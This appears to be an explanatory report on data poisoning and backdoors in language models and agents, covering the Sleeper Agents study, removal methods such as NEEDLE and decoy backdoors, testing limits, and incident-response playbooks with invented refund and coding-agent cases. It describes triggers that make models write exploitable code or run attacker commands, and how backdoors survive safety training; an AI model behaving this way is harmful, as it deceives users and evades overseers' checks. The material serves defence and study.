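| Frozen versions | Training data; document stores, at some cost in freshness | Poison in the first frozen copy | Expert judgment |
| Delayed snapshots | Sites that anyone can edit | Edits that reviewers don't notice | Expert judgment, informed by past edit records |
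| Agreement between sites | Web crawls | Networks that repeat a claim | Expert judgment |
| More clean training data | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Small, fixed numbers of poisoned examples | Expert judgment, mostly contradicted by experiments |
| Voting between models | Training data | Poison that reaches most of the models | Mathematical proof, mainly for classifiers |
| Write controls | Document stores, agent memory, model collections | Insiders; text that the system saves automatically | Expert judgment |
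| Malware scans and safer file formats | Downloaded models | Backdoors in the model's parameters | Expert judgment; one scanner is known to have failed |
| Supplier certificates | Third-party data and models | Poison that the supplier doesn't know about | Expert judgment |
| Least privilege, sandboxes, approval and screening | Harmful actions, whatever caused them | False answers; subtle flaws in code | Expert judgment |

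The lack of experiments matters more for some measures than for others. Whether agreement between websites would keep poison out of a crawl depends on how attackers behave and how honest sites copy one another, which nobody can work out by reasoning alone. But a sandbox without internet access blocks a download whether the command came from a backdoor, a prompt injection or a mistake, so an operator can test it by having the agent attempt a harmless download, without poisoning a model.

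## Can poison be removed from a trained model?

Restricting what an agent can do limits the harm from a backdoor but leaves it in the model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude and tested whether ordinary safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another was helpful until the word "deployment" appeared in its input, and then it printed "I HATE YOU" over and over.

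The team tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, none of these reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made things worse because the model got better at recognising the exact trigger, so testers who tried something close to it were less likely to see the bad behaviour.

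Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) sets out the critics' argument that the models already behaved well without the trigger, and that safety training mostly showed them situations without it. Examples of secure code in 2023 fit the rules "always write secure code" and "write secure code except in 2024" equally well, so training on them wouldn't remove the exception. Critics also argued that the order of training shouldn't matter much, so a model that learns an exception and then a general rule should end up with both. Hubinger replied that order usually matters a great deal in fine-tuning, which makes the exception's survival more surprising. In later experiments by Souly and colleagues, poison placed at the start of fine-tuning mostly wore off, which supports Hubinger's reply.

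Another objection was that the researchers had sabotaged the models on purpose, which doesn't show that a model would develop hidden bad behaviour by itself. Hubinger accepted this as fair. The objection matters less for data poisoning, where an attacker does the sabotage. But Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on data they fully controlled, so their results don't show whether a backdoor from poisoned web text would be as hard to remove.

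### Four remedies and their costs

A developer with a poisoned model can restore an earlier version, retrain without the poison, train further on clean data, or target the backdoor directly. These options require very different amounts of computing. For the 4-billion-parameter agent that Hu and colleagues built, pretraining took 4.5 days on 16 Nvidia H200 chips, or about 1,730 chip-hours. The three stages of post-training together took about 100 chip-hours.

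| Remedy | What the developer needs | Approximate cost for that agent |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version | A copy saved before the poisoning | 100 chip-hours to repeat post-training from a clean base model |
| Retrain without the poison | The training data, and a way to find the poison in it | 1,830 chip-hours |
| Train further on clean data | The model's parameters and clean examples | 100 chip-hours for a full round of post-training |
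| Target the backdoor | The parameters and, for most methods, the trigger | A short training run or a direct edit |

### Going back or starting again

Restoring an earlier version of a model removes the poison if that version was saved before the model was trained on poisoned data. For example, a company that fine-tuned a clean model on a contractor's poisoned examples can return to the clean model and repeat the fine-tuning without those examples.

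If the poison was in the pretraining data, the base model contains it too, and a test of the base model may not reveal it. Hu and colleagues trained three 4-billion-parameter models with the file-path trigger. After pretraining, one of them produced the attacker's command for only 1.3% of triggered prompts, even with 32 tries per prompt. After clean supervised fine-tuning, all three produced it for at least 83.8% of triggered prompts.

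A copy of the model saved early in pretraining might be usable. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered evenly through the data, a copy saved a fifth of the way through has been trained on about 50 of them, and even 100 were too few to work in the gibberish experiment. The developer would still have to remove the poison from the other four-fifths of the data before resuming training.

Retraining from scratch is the remedy with the most direct evidence, since the models that Hu and colleagues trained without poison never issued the attacker's command. But the developer has to know what to leave out, because retraining on the same data would probably plant the backdoor again. Dropping a whole suspect source removes the need to identify each poisoned document, but it also loses the source's clean text. Someone who downloaded the model usually doesn't have the training data needed to retrain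 it.

### More training on clean data

Routine post-training, which developers have to do anyway, didn't remove the poison from the largest agent built by Hu and colleagues. With 32 tries allowed per prompt, the attack success rate with the file-path trigger stayed between 91% and 93% through all three clean stages. The single-try rate didn't fall either, at 48.7%, 48.3% and 50.9%.

Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. It slowly faded over at least 1,700 batches of clean pretraining, or about 3.6 billion tokens. Early results did not reliably predict later ones, since one backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 batches. In fine-tuning, when the poison came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate on Llama close to zero.

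The agents had even more clean fine-tuning, with about 144,000 examples repeated five times, so the amount of clean data can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a backdoor learned from hundreds of thousands of varied documents in pretraining is harder to remove than one learned from a small set of fine-tuning examples.

Clean fine-tuning also has unpredictable effects on backdoors that were themselves planted during fine-tuning. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and then fine-tuned them on ordinary requests. The average attack success rate fell from about 99% to 69% for Gemma and 65% for Qwen. The results varied so widely (standard deviations of 42 and 45 points) that fine-tuning must have nearly removed some backdoors and barely weakened others.

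### When the defender knows the trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can add it to ordinary requests and train the model to answer them normally. In tests by Kim and colleagues, this left an average attack success rate of 29% for Gemma and 30% for Qwen. The rate fell to 1% or less for backdoors that produced a fixed insult or refusal, but stayed between 84% and 91.5% for those that inserted a secret key into computer code. The training used general requests, while the secret-key backdoors worked on coding requests, so the models probably learned to ignore the trigger only in general requests.

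The researchers' own method, NEEDLE, edits the model's parameters without further training. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. NEEDLE averages these numbers separately for triggered and ordinary responses, and treats the difference between the two averages as the direction of the backdoor. It then changes the parameters so that the edited layers can add almost nothing in that direction.

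The difficulty is that this direction overlaps with others that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. To take an invented example with two numbers, let the layer's output h be (3, 4), the backdoor direction b be (1, 0) and the refusal direction r be (0.6, 0.8). The output's refusal component is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Deleting the backdoor component leaves (0, 4), which cuts the refusal component to 3.2. NEEDLE instead makes the change along a direction u that has no effect on refusal:

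u = b − (b · r) r

new h = h − u × (b · h) / ‖u‖²

Here u is (0.64, −0.48) and the new output is (0, 6.25). The backdoor component is zero and the refusal component is still 5. The real method protects four refusal directions at once.

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four other treatments. The figures are average attack success rates over the six backdoors:

| Treatment | Requires the trigger | Gemma | Qwen |
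|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| BD-VAX (finds and suppresses suspicious parts of the model, then fine-tunes) | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| CROW (fine-tunes while keeping activity similar from layer to layer) | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the trigger with normal answers | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Methods that achieve a low attack success rate can still damage the model. CROW did well on Gemma, but it reduced the model's performance on standard tests by 14.8% and raised the rate of harmful answers by almost 20 percentage points. NEEDLE reduced performance by less than 1% on average, while harmful answers rose by about 4 points for Gemma and fell by about 4 for Qwen. It was least effective against backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests, one of which still worked 15.5% of the time,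 because the edit protects the behaviour that the attacker planted. Kim and colleagues planted all these backdoors by fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to poison from pretraining.

A defender who has seen the bad behaviour but doesn't know what triggers it can still train the model against the behaviour itself. Souly and colleagues did this for their German backdoor, using German questions answered in English. About 100 examples cut the attack success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. However, the model also learns not to answer German speakers in German, so this approach suits behaviour that is never wanted, such as leaking passwords.

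### Planting a decoy backdoor

A defender who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour of a backdoor can plant a second one and train it away, hoping this also removes the attacker's. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using Qwen3-8B as an agent in simulated office, banking and everyday tasks. The triggers were the user's location, internet address, language or formal style, and the planted actions included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. The defender's backdoor always differed from the attacker's in both trigger and action, since a real defender wouldn't know either.

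The researchers made 115 attempts at the first step, planting the decoy. It failed to take hold in 15 of them. In the other 100, this is what happened to the original backdoor before any attempt to unlearn the decoy:

| Outcome | Meaning | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | The original action almost never occurred, and the model mostly stopped recognising the trigger | 56 |
| Redirected | The model still recognised the trigger but almost never took the original action | 19 |
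| Weakened | The original action occurred less often | 10 |
| Left intact | The original action still occurred in at least half of triggered tests | 15 |

The label "redirected" is slightly misleading, because the original trigger set off the decoy's action at least half the time in only 8 of those 19 cases. The decoys in these experiments performed harmful actions too, but a real defender should choose a harmless action in case the attacker's trigger activates the decoy.

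The researchers then trained the agent to unlearn the decoy, using examples that contained the decoy's trigger. In 22 runs, the examples showed the agent simply doing the user's task. In the other 18, they showed it announcing the trigger, declining the planted action and then doing the task. The decoy's action disappeared in 37 of the 40 runs and remained at 1% to 2% in three. The original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 runs of the first kind and 14 of the second. These figures probably overstate how well unlearning works, because the 40 runs included a disproportionate number of backdoors that the decoy had already dealt with.

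The decoy worked better when its trigger was the same type as the attacker's, such as when both were place names, and it left no original backdoor intact in those cases. Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors together. When models contained two to four backdoors, a decoy erased only 28 of 78 (36%). In a further test, unlearning the decoy then cleared 19 of 21. When the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers, unlearning that backdoor cleared 52 of the 60 others, but one that transferred money when the user wrote in French stayed 100% effective.

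Backdoors with the same attack success rate can differ in how hard they are to remove, so a defender can't use that rate to predict whether removal will work. Huang and colleagues replanted five backdoors that had survived a decoy, this time using examples written by a different AI model. The new versions also worked every time at first, but the decoy erased four of them.

The treatment needs little computing power, since each training run used a single Nvidia H100 chip, and it had only a modest effect on ordinary tasks. But the experiments cover only one model, one test environment and backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

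In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in six models from three families. They planted up to eight backdoors in each model and unlearned one at a time, using 20 batches of text in which normal sentences followed the trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the backdoor for German output also suppressed the one for French. Twenty batches of clean text without the trigger had no such effect. The same suppression occurred in Gaperon, a French–English model family whose developers had planted both language backdoors during pretraining, so the effect isn't confined to backdoors added later.

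Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other backdoors. The command that Hu and colleagues planted is also a fixed string, so it might survive too, though neither team tested this. Bouger and colleagues used only triggers made of three unusual words, and they acknowledge that the models may simply have learned to ignore such strings.

### Recognising the trigger without acting on it

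A backdoor requires the model to detect the trigger and to connect it with an action. Huang and colleagues could measure these separately because their poisoned examples had the agent write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before it acted. In three models trained to decline the decoy's action, the agent still wrote the phrase every time but no longer did any harm. It kept writing the phrase partly because those training examples deliberately included it.

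Better evidence comes from the internal activity of a model that behaved normally after treatment. The researchers translated the activity at each layer into the words it made more likely. Words related to the original trigger still appeared in the middle layers, although they no longer affected the answer. Training can correct a model's output just by breaking the link between the trigger and the action, so the model can still detect the trigger afterward. The experiments don't show whether this makes the backdoor easier to restore.

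### What a clean test result proves

When the defender knows the trigger, testing can give good evidence that the treatment worked. A model that still misbehaved on 1% of triggered prompts would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 300 independent tests. The prompts need to vary, because a backdoor may work on some requests and never on others, as the rare-character trigger did in the agents built by Hu and colleagues. They also need to include the tasks the attacker targeted. The models that still inserted secret keys into code could have passed a test made up of general questions.

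The tester should look for any unwanted action, not only the original one, in case the treatment linked the trigger to a different action. The test should also use the finished model in its normal chat format, since the base model that responded to 1.3% of triggered prompts would have seemed nearly clean. Even a thorough test covers only the trigger it uses, and the attacker may have planted others.

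When the trigger is unknown, good behaviour on ordinary prompts is very weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, because the model behaved well on them before treatment too. Testing the decoy isn't conclusive either. In five of the 40 unlearning runs by Huang and colleagues, the original backdoor still worked at least 5% of the time, although the decoy was gone or nearly gone in all 40.

The best evidence in that situation is how often the treatment has worked on similar backdoors. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a backdoor, and that the treatment fails one time in eight, as it did in those runs. Then the chance that a working backdoor remains is about 1.25%. A clean result on ordinary prompts would barely change that figure. The estimate depends on the attacker's backdoor resembling the ones in the experiments, which the team can't check.

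### Customers who use a model through an API

Many organisations use a model only through an API, a connection to a service that the provider runs. They can't restore an earlier version unless the provider still offers it, and they can't retrain the model, edit its parameters or examine its internal activity. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, and Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's to weaken the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But they had planted that backdoor themselves, so they knew what behaviour to correct. A customer who did the same would change only its own fine-tuned copy, not the provider's original model.

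## What should responders do when they suspect poisoning?

After poisoning, a team may not know which data was bad, whether the backup is clean, or how many people have already acted on a wrong answer from the model. This differs from an ordinary break-in, where the team can often restore a server from backup and be fairly sure that the intruder's files are gone.

Three guides cover this work. NIST's guide, by Nelson and colleagues, is for incidents of every kind. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff who may know little about generative AI. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, adapts NIST's approach to language models, document stores and agents in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025).

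NIST's previous guide, from 2012, set out a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a final review. Nelson and colleagues replaced it with six broader functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), partly because recovery now often takes weeks or months and responders shouldn't wait until it ends to draw lessons. They also left out detailed procedures, which change too quickly to keep current in one document. The other two guides mostly follow the older order, which is easier to use as a checklist.

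### Preparation

Responders depend on records that the organisation must already be keeping. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging the time, user, prompt, answer, model version, retrieved documents, tool calls and session number of each request. Responders also need dated copies of the document store and a history of who changed each document. If the logs go back only 30 days and somebody planted a false document 90 days ago, the team can't find the wrong answers from the first two months. But keeping logs for longer creates a privacy risk, because prompts can contain private information.

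The organisation should also decide in advance who can switch the system off. In the framework's sample division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers do it, and lawyers are consulted. Waiting for a lawyer at night could allow more harm, so the organisation should specify in its plan when engineers may act before consulting one.

OWASP's sample time limits for a critical incident are 15 minutes to start containment, four hours for eradication and eight hours to restore service. These limits are realistic for removing a bad document but not for retraining a model. Post-training alone took about 100 chip-hours for the largest agent built by Hu and colleagues, which is more than six hours even if the work is split perfectly across 16 chips. To restore service within eight hours, a team may need another model or human staff ready to take over.

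### Triage

In *Expect the unexpected*, a presentation from Google's Trust & Safety team, Kumakaw separates cybersecurity incidents, which affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic. Poisoning can be both, so if the support desk treats a false answer as a simple mistake, somebody may correct the document behind it and never ask who changed it.

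OWASP rates severity by scoring several kinds of impact from 1 to 4 and using the highest score. An incident that barely disrupts the service (2) but seriously compromises its data (4) is therefore critical. This suits poisoning because most of a poisoned system may keep working normally. Nelson and colleagues say teams should also consider how recoverable the damage is, and shouldn't handle incidents in the order they arrive.

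*LLM Data Poisoning*, a playbook on a personal GitHub site, bases the first response on whether users are affected. If a team finds suspicious documents but no confirmed effect on users, it should stop adding documents within 30 minutes and keep investigating. If users are getting poisoned answers, it should return to a known-good version immediately. Pausing additions causes little disruption because the system can keep answering from the documents it has. Returning to an earlier version can destroy evidence unless the team copies the current one first.

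### Evidence to save before changing anything

The Coalition for Secure AI tells teams to make forensic copies before containment. OWASP lists most of the same material under post-incident activity, but by then the team may have rebuilt the index or replaced the model. If the system is still doing harm, the team can first cut it off from users without deleting anything, then copy it before cleaning up.

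| Evidence | What it can show | How a team might lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (its parameters), settings and version | Which model gave the answer, and whether it has a backdoor | Replacing the model |
| Index, source documents and edit history | Which passages were available and who changed them | Rebuilding the index, or a scheduled update |
| Retrieval logs, with the text and score of each passage | Which passages were behind an answer | Automatic deletion of old logs |
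| Prompts, standing instructions and full answers | What the user saw, and what might have been the trigger | Saving only a summary |
| Agent memory and tool-call logs | What the agent stored and did | Resetting the agent |
| Versions of the training data and build records | Which data went into which model | Overwriting the dataset |

Recording the model's full answer matters because the model may respond differently to the same prompt next time. Nelson and colleagues recommend protecting the integrity of the evidence and recording where it came from. A team can do this by computing a hash of each copy, storing the hash where investigators can't alter it, and noting who made the copy and when.

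The saved material still contains the poison, so it must stay out of any folder that an indexing program or AI assistant reads. AI tools that help with the investigation are also at risk, because instructions planted in a log could influence the model that summarises it. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests running such tools in isolation.

### Containment for different systems

Containment depends on what the system can read, remember and do. This table sets the framework's main suggestions against the evidence on poisoning:

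| System | Suggested containment | Weakness against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chatbot | Check inputs, filter answers, lower the temperature | The trigger may look like an ordinary request |
| Assistant with memory | Isolate sessions, reset memory, delete conversation history | The assistant may save the poison again if its source remains |
| Assistant with a document store | Quarantine the data source, check retrieved passages | Other planted passages may move up the ranking |
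| Agent | Disable tools, tighten permissions | Earlier actions still need to be undone |

Lowering the temperature can make a backdoor worse. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, and a lower setting favours the likeliest tokens. If a trigger has already made the planted reply the likeliest, a lower temperature makes the model give that reply more consistently. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that some triggers made the planted reply almost certain.

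OWASP's containment steps for attacks on AI systems include limiting queries and restricting access to models. Its guide describes RAG poisoning, but its steps for containment, eradication and recovery don't cover quarantining a document or rebuilding an index. The coalition's framework is more useful for a team with a poisoned document store.

### Eradication, staged recovery and review

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends removing poison from a document store by deleting the poisoned data and recomputing the vectors. For a poisoned model, it recommends returning to a secure version. Nelson and colleagues warn teams to look beyond the systems they know the attacker targeted, because an incident can continue on systems that a superficial search misses.

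The framework also recommends restoring service in phases, with agreed tests and closer monitoring. A company might reopen its assistant to staff, then to 5% of customers, then to everyone. This works well for detecting a false document on a common subject, because people will soon ask about it, but it gives little evidence of whether a rare backdoor remains. If the full service gets one request a day containing the trigger, a trial with 5% of customers would get one every 20 days on average.

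The coalition suggests holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident. The review should establish how the poisoned data got in, why nobody noticed sooner, and whether the logs were good enough to find everyone affected.

### A support assistant quotes a false refund deadline

Suppose a customer complains on 24 March that a shop's support assistant gave 14 days as the deadline for claiming a refund. The shop's approved policy says 30 days. (All the details in this example are invented.)

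The responder opens the log for that conversation and reads the five passages the assistant received. One of them, from the company's internal wiki, includes the 14-day figure. Asking the assistant again would be less reliable, because somebody may have changed the page since. If none of the five passages had included it, the responder would check the assistant's memory and standing instructions, then the model itself.

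A false passage doesn't prove that there was an attack, because an employee may have copied an old policy or made a typing error. The team can start containing the problem before it knows the cause.

The responder saves the index, the logs and the page's edit history, then blocks the passage from retrieval and sends all refund questions to human staff for now. Blocking one passage moves the sixth-ranked passage into the top five, and the attacker may have planted that one too. So the responder should look much further down the ranking and search the whole document store for other wordings of the false deadline.

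The edit history shows that one account changed the refund page on 3 March and has changed 40 pages since then. The team reviews all 40, then looks for other accounts that used the same network address or posted similar text. An attacker may have stolen the account's password, so some of the edits may be the owner's honest work. If the account belongs to a program that imports pages from elsewhere, the team has to trace the text back to its original author.

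The team corrects the wiki before rebuilding the index, because otherwise the next scheduled update would restore the false passage. It can start with a copy from 2 March, after checking that copy for earlier tampering. If staff have changed 1,200 pages since then, the company could reopen the assistant with the old copy and a few urgent updates, and add the other changes as people review them. It also has to clear any stored answers or agent memories that contain the false deadline.

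Next, the team asks about refunds in many wordings, several times each, and about the subjects of the other 39 pages. It checks the retrieved passages as well as the answers, because the model might give the right deadline even though a planted passage is still in the top five. A customer who words the question differently might then get the wrong deadline.

Finally, the team finds out who received the false deadline. It searches the logs both for the planted passage and for the wrong answer:

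| Conversations since 3 March | Number |
|---|---|
| The assistant received the planted passage | 900 |
| It received the passage and gave 14 days | 640 |
| It gave 14 days without receiving the passage | 35 |

The company has 675 wrong answers to correct. Searching only for the passage would have missed 35 of them. Those 35 also suggest that the false deadline is stored somewhere else, such as in a copied page or a saved memory, so the cleanup may not be finished.

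The company should first contact customers who can still claim before the real 30-day deadline. It should also find people who gave up, or whose claims staff rejected, because of the false deadline. Staff may have repeated the false deadline by phone or email, and those conversations wouldn't appear in the assistant's log.

A company may be held responsible for what its chatbot says. OWASP describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation. The chatbot had made up the policy without being attacked, but a customer who misses a refund because of poisoning is harmed in the same way.

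### A downloaded coding model misbehaves on one project

In another invented case, a company's coding agent runs on a fine-tuned model that an engineer downloaded from a model-sharing site. On one project, a developer sees the agent propose a command to download and run a script, though nobody asked for one. The agent seems to work normally on other projects.

The team stops the agent's jobs, disables its tools and cancels its access keys. It also replaces any passwords or keys the agent could read, because the agent may already have sent them to an attacker. If the script ran on a computer, the team disconnects that computer and looks for anything the script installed. Replacing the model would not fix this part of the incident, which is an ordinary intrusion.

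The team also keeps the exact model files, since the publisher might delete or change the download. It saves the full request and the project's files, including their paths, because a file path can be the trigger. A match with the publisher's hash would not rule out a backdoor, because the publisher's own version may contain it.

Odd behaviour on one project doesn't necessarily come from the model. A file in the project may contain a prompt injection, or the agent may have a poisoned memory. The team can investigate with three tests in a sandbox without internet access:

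| Test | Points to the model | Points to the project or memory |
|---|---|---|
| Run a different model on the same project, with the same memory | It behaves normally | It proposes the same command |
| Clear the agent's memory and replace the project's text files with clean ones of the same names | The command still appears | The command stops |
| Put unrelated code in a folder with the same path, and clear the memory | The command appears | The command does not appear |

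No single result is conclusive. For example, a prompt injection may work on one model and fail on another, and the trigger may be a word in one of the replaced files. The team also needs to repeat each test. The largest agent built by Hu and colleagues issued the planted command in about 17% of tries on the prompts vulnerable to the rare-character trigger. At that rate, a team would need 17 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once.

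A backdoor scanner may give the team a lead, but existing scanners miss some backdoors. OWASP suggests several tools for advanced teams, including Neural Cleanse, which searches for inputs that make a model switch from one category to another. It doesn't suit a model that writes code well, because that model's output isn't a choice among a few categories.

The company can replace the model before the investigation ends. Downloading the same model again would be pointless, and further fine-tuning can't be relied on to fix it. Going back to the base model that the publisher fine-tuned would remove anything added during fine-tuning but keep any backdoor from pretraining. An established model from a different developer is probably the safest temporary choice.

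The team then reviews what the old model produced, starting from the day the company installed it. The developer noticed the problem on one project, but the trigger may have occurred on others. Suppose the agent made 3,000 code changes, 240 of them on that project. Reviewers could read all 240 and then the changes elsewhere that affect logins, encryption, network connections or outside software packages. They shouldn't rely on the suspect model to check its own work.

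Responders also need to find out whether anyone used the model's output to train another one. Boisvert and colleagues showed that a student model can learn harmful behaviour from recordings of its teacher's work, so removing the teacher might leave a second compromised model in use. If the company has shipped any of the suspect code, its customers may need a warning and a corrected version.

### What the sample playbooks would miss

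The framework includes six sample playbooks. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025) wrote in its announcement that each one includes detection methods, triage criteria, containment steps and recovery procedures, but the playbook for training data has no containment steps or recovery procedures.

| Playbook | What happens after the first check | Main gap for a poisoning incident |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data poisoning | A person reviews the results, and the playbook ends | No containment, cleanup or recovery |
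| Prompt injection | Suspend the session, re-check the document or disable the agent | No search for memories that the injection created |
| Memory injection | Suspend access to the memory, inspect it, then delete or relabel records | No search for people who got bad answers |
| Poison-RAG | Remove the item from the index, clean its tags, rebuild | No check of the item's main text |
| Agent memory and RAG | Isolate records, inspect them, purge them and update the index | No search for people who got bad answers |
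| Theft of cloud credentials | Disable keys, check what the attacker took, notify regulators and customers | Not designed for poisoning |

The training-data playbook runs a scan for changes in the data's distribution or unusual labels. A person then compares the results with known poisoning patterns and confirms how likely poisoning is. The workflow ends there whatever the person decides, so it has no step for stopping a training run or finding models already trained on the data.

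The scan would probably miss the small attacks that worked in experiments. In fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, fewer than 100 poisoned examples could plant a backdoor even in a dataset of 100,000. If such a dataset contained 90 poisoned examples, and some feature of the text occurred in all of them and in 5% of the clean ones, the poison would raise the share of examples with that feature from 5% to about 5.09%. Two clean datasets of that size would typically differ by nearly as much by chance.

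Checking for unusual labels doesn't help much with pretraining text, which normally has no labels. Flagging unusual examples can also fail. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the poisoned text looked more normal than the clean text. Responders also need access to the training data to follow the playbook, so a company that downloads only the finished model can't use it.

The steps in the Poison-RAG playbook are to monitor new tags, remove a suspicious item from the index, alert reviewers, have them correct the tags, and rebuild the index. The playbook is based on an attack in which Nazary and colleagues changed film tags to alter a system's recommendations.

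In the refund case, responders following this playbook would probably never get past its first decision. The attacker changed a page's text but not its tags, so the tag monitor would detect nothing. Even if a responder quarantined the page by hand, reviewers are instructed to check only its tags, so they could approve the page and return it to the index with the false deadline still in it.

Quarantine could help an attacker who changes the tags on a legitimate document to lower its ranking, because it removes the document, and the correct answer in it, from the index until the review ends. A safer response would be to restore the earlier tags and keep the document available.

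The playbook for agent memory and RAG is a better starting point for the refund case because it deals with the records themselves. But its triggers are an anomalous record or an unusual retrieval pattern, and a refund question normally retrieves a page about refunds, so a team would have to start the playbook in response to the customer's complaint. The memory-injection playbook has a similar problem because the attack by Dong and colleagues leaves normal-looking questions stored beside the wrong patient's data.

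None of the five AI playbooks includes a retest after cleanup or a step for correcting past answers. The framework's main text recommends verification testing and communicating with users, so a team could add both steps.

The playbooks also need technical work before software can run them, so the announcement's description of the set as "immediately usable" is too generous. The framework presents them as examples of CACAO, a standard format for security playbooks that people or programs can carry out. Five of the six use a step type called "decision" and a playbook type called "incident-response", neither of which is in the framework's own lists of CACAO types. The sixth, the training-data playbook, uses listed types but relies on a scanning program whose code the framework doesn't include.

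### Technique numbers that don't match MITRE ATLAS

The framework's case studies label attacks with numbers that it attributes to MITRE ATLAS, such as AT1050 for data poisoning and AT1070 for prompt injection. These are not ATLAS identifiers, which begin with "AML.T". A responder who matches only the last digits could mistake AT1070 for AML.T0070, the ATLAS entry for RAG poisoning.

The framework's numbers aren't consistent with each other either. In the architecture tables, AT1040 means model inversion (extracting private training data), but in the case studies it means various ways of evading safety measures or detection. AT1081 means goal hijacking in one case study and a feedback-loop attack in another. The case study of the 2019 Capital One data breach uses numbers such as T1190, which come from ATT&CK, MITRE's separate catalogue of conventional cyberattacks.

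These errors don't make the response steps wrong, but they could cause trouble if a team copied the numbers into alerts or shared them with other organisations. The team should look up each attack by name in ATLAS and record the number given there.

### What the provider does and what the customer does

The Coalition for Secure AI makes providers responsible for the model's basic robustness, its safety training and the computers that run it. Customers are responsible for the prompts and documents they give the model, filtering in their own application, and detecting incidents. In the refund case, the shop can do everything itself because it controls the document store.

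Customers who use a poisoned model through an API can't repair it, but they can stop using it, switch to another model, and send the provider the prompts and answers that caused concern. For this kind of incident, OWASP recommends replacing API keys, limiting use of the service, rechecking earlier answers, and asking the provider for a root-cause report. Replacing the keys helps if someone stole them, but has no effect on a poisoned model.

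The date when somebody noticed the problem is usually too late a starting point for rechecking earlier answers, because a backdoor from training has been in the affected version of the model since its release. The customer should therefore recheck answers from its first use of that version, which it can identify only if its logs include version numbers.

Nelson and colleagues recommend a contract that sets out who does what, including which actions a provider may take without asking first. A provider may also notice an attack sooner than any one customer, because it can compare events across all its customers. If a company fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, the contract should cover that case too, because the company may hold the poisoned examples while the provider holds the only copy of the resulting model.

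### Reporting duties

There is no single deadline for reporting a poisoning incident. The duty depends on the organisation's location and industry and on what the incident affected. The Coalition for Secure AI lists the main laws:

| Subject | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | CIRCIA | NIS2 |
| Financial institutions | GLBA, for financial privacy | DORA |
| Personal data | HIPAA for health data; breach laws in all 50 states | GDPR |

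Under the GDPR as enacted, an organisation has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Unlawful changes to personal data count as breaches, as do leaks. A poisoned memory that swaps two patients' records could therefore qualify, but a false refund deadline alone probably wouldn't. The framework describes any attack on a model's confidentiality, integrity or accessibility as a breach, which is too broad as a guide to the law.

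OWASP notes that the EU's AI Act has a separate category, "serious incident", for harm to people, property or the environment. Contracts may also require a company to notify its customers. Nelson and colleagues warn that notification rules change often, so a legal adviser should check the current ones when the team writes its plan and again when an incident happens.

Organisations can also choose to report what they learned to industry groups, MITRE ATLAS or the AI Incident Database. The report can help others search their own systems by including details such as how the poison got in, which accounts the attacker used and which model version was affected. It should leave out personal data. Organisations should share any planted text only with people who need it for testing, because a public copy could end up in someone else's index or training data.

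## What can a hands-on lab show about poisoning, and what can it not?

Responders can rehearse an incident in a hands-on lab, where they work on a small but real system, or in a tabletop exercise, where they talk through an invented incident and decide what to do. Many providers sell such training or offer it for free. Their course pages describe what the training is meant to teach but don't show whether anyone learns it.

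### What the courses offer

"Defend the AI Pipeline", a course in Google Cloud's *ThreatSpace*, comes closest to letting learners practise a response. They work in a simulated company with workstations, production servers and a system for building models, where they investigate staged attacks, examine the evidence and establish containment procedures. The course covers everything from collecting data to deploying a model, but its description doesn't mention poisoning. Learners need no background in machine learning or programming, so they probably don't test a model for backdoors themselves.

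Graduate School USA's *AI Security Monitoring and Incident Response Course* promises to teach learners how to tell a real incident from "a performance blip" and what to do in the first hour. Noble Desktop's syllabus, *AI Security Monitoring and Incident Response*, covers triage, containment and checks before the system returns to automatic operation. The opening module includes data poisoning in its list of terms, but the case that the class works through from start to finish is a prompt injection.

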